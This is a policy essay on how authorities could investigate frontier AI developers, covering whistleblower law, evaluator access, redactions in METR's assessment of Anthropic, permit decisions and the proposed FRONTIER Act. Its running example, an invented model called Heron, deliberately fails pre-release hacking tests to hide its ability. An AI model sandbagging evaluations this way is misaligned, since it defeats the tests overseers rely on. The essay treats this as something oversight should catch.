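California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many safety researchers would qualify, but an accountant probably would not. The whistleblower must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague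 with the power to act on them.

METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 does not protect an employee for telling it about even a serious concern. The law might have protected the three researchers if they had taken such a concern to a manager first and could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising it. The open letter came after the dismissals, so it could not have caused them.

According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections as of January 2026, although the state's general employment law protects people who report some public dangers to a supervisor or public body. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers. The tool may help officials learn of a problem, but it could do little for a researcher in San Francisco who loses their job for reporting one.

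A better law would protect anyone who honestly answers an investigator's questions, and would count outside evaluators approved by the authority as investigators. It would not protect an employee who sent an evaluator a copy of the weights or secrets unrelated to the inquiry. A company that dismissed a witness would have to prove that it would have done so anyway. California already puts a similar burden on employers in other whistleblower cases.

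### Compelled or negotiated access

Some developers have offered to give outsiders access without a legal order. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers within three weeks.

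An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers every day can learn things an official would not know to ask about. Negotiated access can also start quickly, because nobody has to establish jurisdiction or wait for a court. Compulsion makes a company more careful about what it shows, and its lawyers may spend weeks on an answer an engineer would have given informally. Staff who expect a subpoena may also stop writing down their worries.

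When access is voluntary, companies decide when to give it. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. The AI Office could not yet compel access at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive is unusually friendly to outside evaluation. A developer with something to hide would have more reason to delay, and it could stop cooperating as soon as the questions became uncomfortable.

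*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that the importance of the goal must outweigh the risk of giving officials so much discretion. An authority could reduce that risk by relying on embedded evaluators for daily oversight and using compulsion only when a company refuses them something important. Perez proposes giving officials and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence.

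For this to work, the evaluators' contracts must let them tell the authority when a company turns them away, and the company must not be able to replace them on its own. An evaluator inside Heron's developer might have heard about the customer's report within a day or two. The authority could then have ordered the developer, before the 30 days ran out, to keep the logs from Heron's most recent weeks.

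## What a report should say and what it may withhold

Few people will ever see the evidence from an investigation, so officials, legislators and outside researchers have to work from the report. What it includes determines how much they can check. They have to take a bare verdict on trust, but if everything is published, rival companies and hackers could also see it.

### The parts of a report

A report on Heron, the invented model that may have hidden its hacking ability, would need nine parts.

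| Part | What it would contain for Heron | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Heron conceal an ability in its pre-release tests? | To see what the investigators did not look into |
| Access | What the company provided, and what it refused | To judge how much the findings can prove |
| Methods | The number of runs, the tools, and the AI model that read the logs | To repeat the work or find its flaws |
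| Facts | Dates, hashes, scores and extracts from transcripts | To use the evidence even if they reject the analysis |
| Findings | What the investigators believe, and how confident they are in each belief | To match any action to the strength of the evidence |
| Causes | Why Heron failed the tests, and what made that more likely | To avoid fixing the wrong thing |
| Disagreement | Any investigator's dissent, with reasons | To know whether a finding was close |
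| Developer's reply | The company's response in its own words | To see which facts it disputes |
| Recommendations | Who should do what, and by when | To check later whether they did it |

A short statement about access can change how much weight readers give the rest of a report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed at the top that they had worked only from the company's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight," so no reader should mistake it for an investigation. They added that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but had redacted nothing.

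Investigators also need to judge a conclusion separately from the evidence a company offers for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. An official who read only the conclusion might have accepted a similar survey for the next model, when there might be no other evidence that the risk was low.

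A report should also state its findings on a fixed scale of confidence, because people understand words such as "likely" very differently. American intelligence agencies use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. AI investigators could adopt it.

### Two ways to write a finding

Suppose that Heron's pre-release test had 100 tasks, of which it solved 22. The investigators might write:

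> Heron showed signs of possible deception during testing. The developer should consider strengthening its safeguards.

A regulator could do very little with this. The company could adjust one filter and say that it had complied, and no new evidence could show the finding to be wrong. The investigators could write this instead:

> Heron worked out the correct answer and then submitted a wrong one in 25 of the 78 tasks it failed. It is very likely (90%) that Heron could already solve at least 40 of the tasks. It is likely (70%) that it failed on purpose, though a fault in the answer form could also explain the errors. The developer should add the safeguards that its policy requires at 40% within 14 days.

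With those 25 answers, Heron would have scored 22 + 25 = 47. Even if the investigators had misread seven of the 25 transcripts, the score would still have reached 40.

The regulator can therefore act without settling whether Heron meant to fail, because the policy depends on what the model can do. The 70% figure matters for a separate decision, whether to trust Heron's other test results. The company also knows it can contest the finding by checking the answer form.

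### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had to decide what to publish from its largest inquiry at Anthropic, which was meant to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than officials expect.

METR spent eleven weeks on the inquiry, which ended on October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures of progress in training, the compute devoted to each area, benchmark scores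 for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

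| What METR looked at | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| All the evidence together | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is less reassuring than it looks because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

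METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, then progress without that contribution would have run at roughly:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the earlier rate

METR called this judgment very uncertain but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

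### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Its stated reason for the redactions was that the details were confidential and could help competitors speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

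The bottlenecks matter to policymakers because a doubled pace may not last long if a shortage of chips or good ideas will soon slow Anthropic down. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers cannot see the analysis.

METR handled the redactions about as well as its agreement allowed. It had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and marked other gaps in the text. It also admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

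METR puts a similar notice on its other reports, so readers can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, came with a notice that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The November notice is a much stronger warning.

METR also disclosed two facts it could easily have left out. Before METR reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, received before or during the work, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

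### The August risk report

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August risk report, that its research was going much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors.

METR had read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

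The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a tiny gap compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. By Anthropic's own account, the chance that the true figure was above two was somewhat less than half, but still substantial. The public read that the figure had not yet passed two, when a fair summary would have said that it possibly had.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the faster progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated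 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The August wording does not seem to have protected any secret. A competitor cannot train a better model by learning that Anthropic's speed-up might exceed two, and in November the company let METR publish an estimate of about two. A developer may have good reasons to hide how it measured something, but it has much weaker reasons to hide how unsure it is of the result.

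### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot fine companies or write safety rules, so it depends heavily on people trusting its reports. The company under investigation often understands the machine best, a problem that the NTSB has had to solve and that AI investigators also face.

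The NTSB handles this through its *party system*, in which organizations with useful expertise, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, help collect facts. Their lawyers and insurers are excluded. The parties can propose findings, but the agency's staff write the analysis without them. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2024, Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation into how a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information.

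The NTSB puts its factual reports, interview records and test results in a *public docket*, often before it publishes its conclusions. Outside engineers can then check whether the conclusions follow from the facts. The docket leaves out some material. Congress has barred the agency from publishing cockpit audio, for example, but lets it release a transcript of the relevant parts. The board's members vote on the final report, and a member who disagrees can attach a dissent.

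Each report ends with a statement of *probable cause*, meaning the most likely explanation of the accident. In June 2025, the NTSB attributed the Alaska Airlines accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It listed weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing factor.

The NTSB does not decide whether anyone broke the law or owes money. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The agency applies this rule to its final report and conclusions, so litigants, including victims, can usually still use its investigators' factual reports. A mechanic can therefore explain a mistake with less fear that the board's analysis will decide a lawsuit.

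Most of this would work for AI. OpenAI's engineers could have helped Wijk and colleagues find and interpret logs without any say over the analysis or the redactions. A docket of transcripts would have let outsiders judge the disagreement over falsified records. A bar on using the conclusions in damages suits might also have made OpenAI's staff more willing to explain why the test continued on June 27. The bar would disadvantage a small victim that could not afford to analyze thousands of transcripts itself, so the authority would need to publish its facts in a form a court could use.

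The analogy is weaker in other respects. The Alaska Airlines inquiry took more than 17 months, and a report on Heron that took as long might describe a model nobody still used. The NTSB partly solves this problem by publishing preliminary reports, usually within about a month, and AI investigators would have to do the same. Publishing a docket of AI transcripts could also do more harm than publishing a description of missing bolts, because the transcripts could contain working attacks.

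The NTSB also starts with an accident, while an AI investigation may start with a suspicion about an ability that has never hurt anyone, so there may be no event whose probable cause it can explain. Crash investigators can compare an aircraft with detailed design standards, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control. An AI report therefore has to justify its methods at greater length, which makes redacting them more damaging.

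### Redaction rules and versions for different readers

California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact the safety documents it must publish, but only where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

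These duties are useful, but the developer makes the first decision about what to withhold, and nobody has to approve it. The rules also cover only the developer's own documents, so an outside investigator's report would need separate rules.

Companies can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report rather than redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February risk report, noted that there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic had relied heavily on evidence it did not publish, such as internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out. A duty to explain redactions would not cover such omissions.

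The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could notice both problems. A verifier who had seen the underlying evidence could warn officials that a published document was misleading.

An authority could go further and write two versions of every report, a full one for officials and a summary for the public. Something similar already happens by agreement. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions for the public version. The summary could end up more favorable than the full text, as happened in August, so someone independent should read both and confirm that they give the same answer with the same confidence.

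### Who should decide

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The argument about malicious actors is strong, but it applies to little of a typical report and weakens with time. Investigators should not publish a method for removing Heron's safeguards while people are still using Heron, but they can publish it once the developer has fixed the weakness. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Downloadable models are an exception, because copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

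The commercial argument for secrecy is harder to assess. If fast AI progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind Anthropic's speed-up could make every competitor more dangerous too. That is a real reason for secrecy, but a company that cared only about profit would give the same one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

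Redaction also removes the evidence that experts most need to argue about. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers might have read it differently, spotting an error or finding a stronger case for acceleration than METR did. Cotra argues more generally that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that others cannot examine.

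Neither of Anthropic's reasons clearly rules out sharing the full assessment in confidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked the company for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on December 4. In its letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off." Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity did not prevent confidential disclosure, and asked for a copy by December 11.

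A company might reasonably fear leaks, since politicians may be no better than engineers at keeping secrets. The committee could avoid most of that risk by reading the document in a secure room and keeping no copy. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings under its newer arrangement. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment, but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no assessment. METR noted that criticizing redactions might jeopardize its future access. A volunteer whose access the company can end may reasonably accept such terms, but an authority with legal powers does not need to.

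An agency that investigates AI systems could borrow from the NTSB's rules on trade secrets. Federal law lets the NTSB share trade secrets with other agencies for official use, and with a congressional committee that has jurisdiction and requests them. The NTSB can also publish them to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections, which it can overrule.

For AI, a judge or another independent reviewer with a security clearance should probably make the final decision on disputed redactions, because officials have their own reasons to hide things, such as a warning they ignored or a flaw they would like to exploit. The developer would propose its redactions within a week or so, with a reason for each, and the investigators would respond.

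The reviewer could let a developer hide how it trains its models, but not whether a model crossed a safety threshold or how confident the investigators were. In METR's case, Anthropic might have been allowed to keep its algorithms secret but required to let METR name the likely bottlenecks. Each redaction would also expire when the information was a year old, unless the company justified it again.

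## How a report can bear on a permit

Officials who receive an investigation's report still have to decide whether the developer may train, use or sell the system. They have six main choices, and whether the developer or the authority should have to prove its case depends on the choice.

| Decision | What the report can contribute | Who should bear the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Evidence that the concern was unfounded or that the developer has fixed the cause | The developer must show that the system meets the standard |
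| Grant with conditions | The particular use, user or weakness that makes the system dangerous | The developer must show that the system is safe enough with the conditions, and the authority must justify each one |
| Delay | The open question, and what evidence would settle it | The authority must name the missing evidence and set an end date |
| Refuse | Evidence of danger, or a record of what the developer would not show | The developer, whose application fails if its evidence does |
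| Suspend | Evidence of a danger that cannot wait for a full hearing | The authority, at first on preliminary evidence |
| Revoke | Findings strong enough to survive a challenge | The authority, after hearing the developer |

American law already divides the burden of proof roughly this way. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, whoever asks for an order normally has to prove the case for it. That means the company when it applies for a permit, and the agency when it tries to take one away. Before withdrawing a permit, the agency must usually tell the holder what is wrong and allow time to fix it, unless the violation was willful or public health or safety requires faster action.

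There are good reasons to protect an existing permit, because the developer has signed contracts and its customers rely on the system. But that protection may force officials to leave a system in use that they would refuse if the developer applied today. If permits expired after a year, the burden of proof would regularly return to the developer.

Often the best use of a detailed report is to set conditions on a permit. The finding that Heron could very likely solve at least 40 of its 100 hacking tasks would support a rule that only vetted security firms may use it for hacking, but not one that stops people from using it to write letters.

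### An example with numbers

Suppose that 5% of the systems an authority designates are unacceptable, meaning that they would cause serious harm if released. An investigation flags 80% of those, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. Out of 1,000 designated systems, 50 are unacceptable and 950 are acceptable, so the investigators write:

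- adverse reports on 40 unacceptable systems and 95 acceptable ones
- clean reports on 10 unacceptable systems and 855 acceptable ones

The chance that a system is unacceptable is then:

after an adverse report: 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

after a clean report: 10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

An adverse report raises the probability that a system is unacceptable about sixfold, but the system is still probably acceptable. These probabilities depend heavily on which systems officials designate. If 20% of designated systems were unacceptable, the probability after the same investigation would be 67% with an adverse report and 5.3% with a clean one.

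To choose a decision, officials also need to know what is at stake. Suppose that releasing the system would bring $10 billion in benefits, and that refusing it brings nothing and costs nothing. If an unacceptable system would do $100 billion of harm, granting the permit after an adverse report is worth, on average:

10 − (0.296 × 100) ≈ −$19.6 billion

Officials could also wait for further tests. If those tests settled the matter, the public would get the benefits only if the system proved acceptable, and would pay for the delay either way. With a delay that costs $2 billion, waiting is worth:

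(0.704 × 10) − 2 ≈ $5.0 billion

The table repeats these calculations for smaller and larger harms, and for a delay that costs $8 billion. Waiting might cost that much if the model was finding flaws in hospital software that attackers were about to exploit. All values are in billions of dollars, and refusing is always worth 0.

| Possible harm | Report | Grant now | Wait, at a cost of 2 | Wait, at a cost of 8 | Best decision |
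|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Adverse | 4.1 | 5.0 | −1.0 | Wait if it costs 2, grant if it costs 8 |
| 20 | Clean | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 | Grant |
| 100 | Adverse | −19.6 | 5.0 | −1.0 | Wait if it costs 2, refuse if it costs 8 |
| 100 | Clean | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 | Grant |
| 1,000 | Adverse | −286.3 | 5.0 | −1.0 | Wait if it costs 2, refuse if it costs 8 |
| 1,000 | Clean | −1.6 | 7.9 | 1.9 | Wait |

The same adverse report can therefore justify a grant, a delay or a refusal. A clean report usually justifies a grant, but not when the possible harm is $1 trillion, because even a 1.2% chance of that harm outweighs the benefits.

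Real tests would not settle the matter. If a second, independent team had the same error rates as the first, another adverse report would raise the 30% to 77%, and a clean one would lower it to about 9%. A second team that reused the first team's tests would probably repeat its mistakes and add very little. Averages also count a disaster as just a large loss. Officials may reasonably want to be more cautious than the table suggests, since they cannot undo a pandemic, and the people it kills may never have benefited from the model.

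Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the numbers. If a report puts the chance that a system is unacceptable at 30%, a developer that has to show its system is acceptable would struggle. But an authority that has to show the system is more likely than not unacceptable would lose, because 30% is less than half. A permit law can avoid this problem by letting officials revoke a permit when the *risk* is too high, which would let them rely on a 30% chance of a large enough harm.

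### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require large developers to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but not to obtain a permit. The registration form covers ownership and contact details, not safety. Even so, the bill has the most developed procedure of any American proposal for restricting a model based on a finding about it.

The procedure starts with private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Each very large developer would have to hire one to check whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

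The first column of results above uses this comparison. With benefits of $10 billion and a possible harm of $100 billion, a model passes if the chance of that harm is below 10%. A model with a 9% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would therefore pass, though few people would accept that risk from one product. The test also would not require a developer to add a cheap safeguard once the benefits outweighed the risk.

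The bill gives no method for comparing deaths with money. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If a verifier used that figure, 51 deaths would count as about $660 million, and a model with $10 billion in benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause those deaths. The definition does not rule out approving such a model, though no sensible verifier would do so. The bill also leaves open whether the developer's profits count as benefits.

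The case for the test is that any useful model carries some risk, so a rule based only on risk would either ban too much or need a threshold for every danger. Daniel King's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving technical standards to verifiers instead of fixing them in law, because capabilities and good practice keep changing. This is a strong argument for flexible testing methods, but a weaker one for letting private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Congress or the new Under Secretary could at least set a limit on that risk.

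### What verifiers can see and do

A developer would have to promptly give its verifier access to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else reasonably necessary. It could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit on access in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The verifier must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. If new information undermines an earlier finding that a model's safeguards were adequate, the verifier must submit another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

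An adverse report does not restrict anything by itself. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The bill sets no penalty for leaving the problem unfixed, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections.

Verifiers have a reason to report problems. They can lose their licenses if models they verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer chooses its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to seem easy to work with. To counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly review of the verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

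### From a referral to an emergency order

If a verifier decides that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, not just the very large ones. The Secretary's order can stop development, release or internal use, or restrict only certain users or uses.

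Suppose that a verifier reaches its conclusion on day 0 and the Secretary serves an order on day 5.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Last day for the verifier to refer the matter to the Secretary |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a *provisional order*, based on a preliminary determination |
| 15 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
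| 45 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 15 |
| 49 | The Secretary issues a *final order*, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons |
| 50 | The provisional order would have lapsed, 45 days after service |
| 139 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary must state in the order the conditions for ending it, and must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed.

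Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified. That is a long time in this industry, though tolerable if the danger was real. A federal court in Washington, D.C., can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

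Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. This may not deter the largest companies. Anthropic was spending roughly $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. The criminal penalties are more threatening, because anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could not escape an order by renaming the model or modifying its weights. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

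The bill loosely defines *imminent catastrophic risk* as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present, but the harm could be years away. The Secretary also need not weigh the model's benefits, so an official could suspend a model that its verifier had correctly passed.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, it was apparently worried that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center. If the FRONTIER Act had been law and this danger had counted as catastrophic, the department would have needed a provisional order, which would have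 lapsed by July 27. But officials could still have imposed export controls based on a smaller danger to national security.

### Criticisms of the bill

The office that would carry out the bill may be its weakest part. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The new office would have 180 days to write the main regulations, with no budget or special power to hire technical experts.

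An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and gave most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that already tests AI models. The fees in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers, but Congress could still fund the new office separately.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by a member of the Canary Institute, welcomes the power to suspend a model but criticizes the procedure that leads to a suspension. Only verifiers have a duty to refer imminent dangers, so the duty covers only about five companies. Nobody has to forward a smaller developer's serious incident report to the Secretary, and the Secretary never has to act. The post also objects that the new office, which it compares to a reporting desk with no detectives, could not issue subpoenas or demand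 documents.

That comparison is fair for the smaller developers but overstated for the largest, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of them and see the evidence behind it. Officials would still rely on a private verifier to ask the questions.

The earlier draft protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention them. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not protect that employee from dismissal. Verifiers would have the right to talk to staff, but staff might be less willing to answer honestly after OpenAI's dismissals.

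The bill would also block new state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as examples of what this clause targets. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state law made it "net-negative as written." The FRONTIER Act's limits are much narrower, but the Canary Institute author notes that they might survive even if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace the state laws.

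### Rival bills and prospects

On July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

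The duty to build a shutdown mechanism fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary order a shutdown but does not explicitly require developers to be able to carry one out. The two bills would be hard to combine, however. The FRONTIER Act would override any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law granting that power expressly mentions the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer could challenge an order from Homeland Security on that ground.

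These bills also had to compete for attention. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

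LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September. The House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which may help. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note that Democrats will control both chambers in January and think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

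### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

American nuclear regulation connects expert reports to permits differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build or run a reactor. Its staff examine the application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, separately reviews the safety case and reports to the commissioners. The report is public, except for classified material. The commissioners must consider it but can disagree.

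Congress made these reports public after a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. In June 1956, the committee warned that there was too little information to show that the planned reactor, Fermi 1, would be safe there. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, withheld the report and issued a construction permit in August. In 1957, Congress established the committee by law and required it to report publicly on each application for a power reactor. Fermi 1 partly melted down in 1966, though little radiation escaped. A loose piece of metal had blocked the coolant, so the accident does not prove that the committee was right in 1956.

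The Supreme Court upheld the Fermi permit in 1961, partly because the company still had to show that the finished reactor was safe before running it. An AI authority could also issue permits in stages, accepting limited evidence of safety before a company trains a model but requiring much stronger evidence before the company uses it internally or releases it.

The committee's advice can also lead to conditions on an approval. In 2020 it reported that NuScale's small reactor design was safe enough to build, but that some questions remained, including one about the steam generators. The NRC approved the design and left the steam generator question to be resolved by companies that later applied to build the reactor.

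A similar committee for AI could read investigators' reports and advise on permits. It would have to work much faster than the NRC, which often takes years to review a new design and is already criticized as slow. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the nuclear committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and have it focus on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy." The most worrying frontier models would probably meet that standard, but a committee that reviewed every minor update would soon fall behind.

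### Separating the investigator from the permit-giver

Officials who approved a model may not want to discover that they were wrong. If they also run the investigation, they can avoid asking who overlooked a warning. A separate investigator can criticize the regulator as well as the company, as the National Transportation Safety Board did after the Alaska Airlines accident. Staff may also speak more freely to an investigator who cannot revoke their employer's permit. And an agency that wants an industry to grow may be too lenient with it. Critics often said this of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

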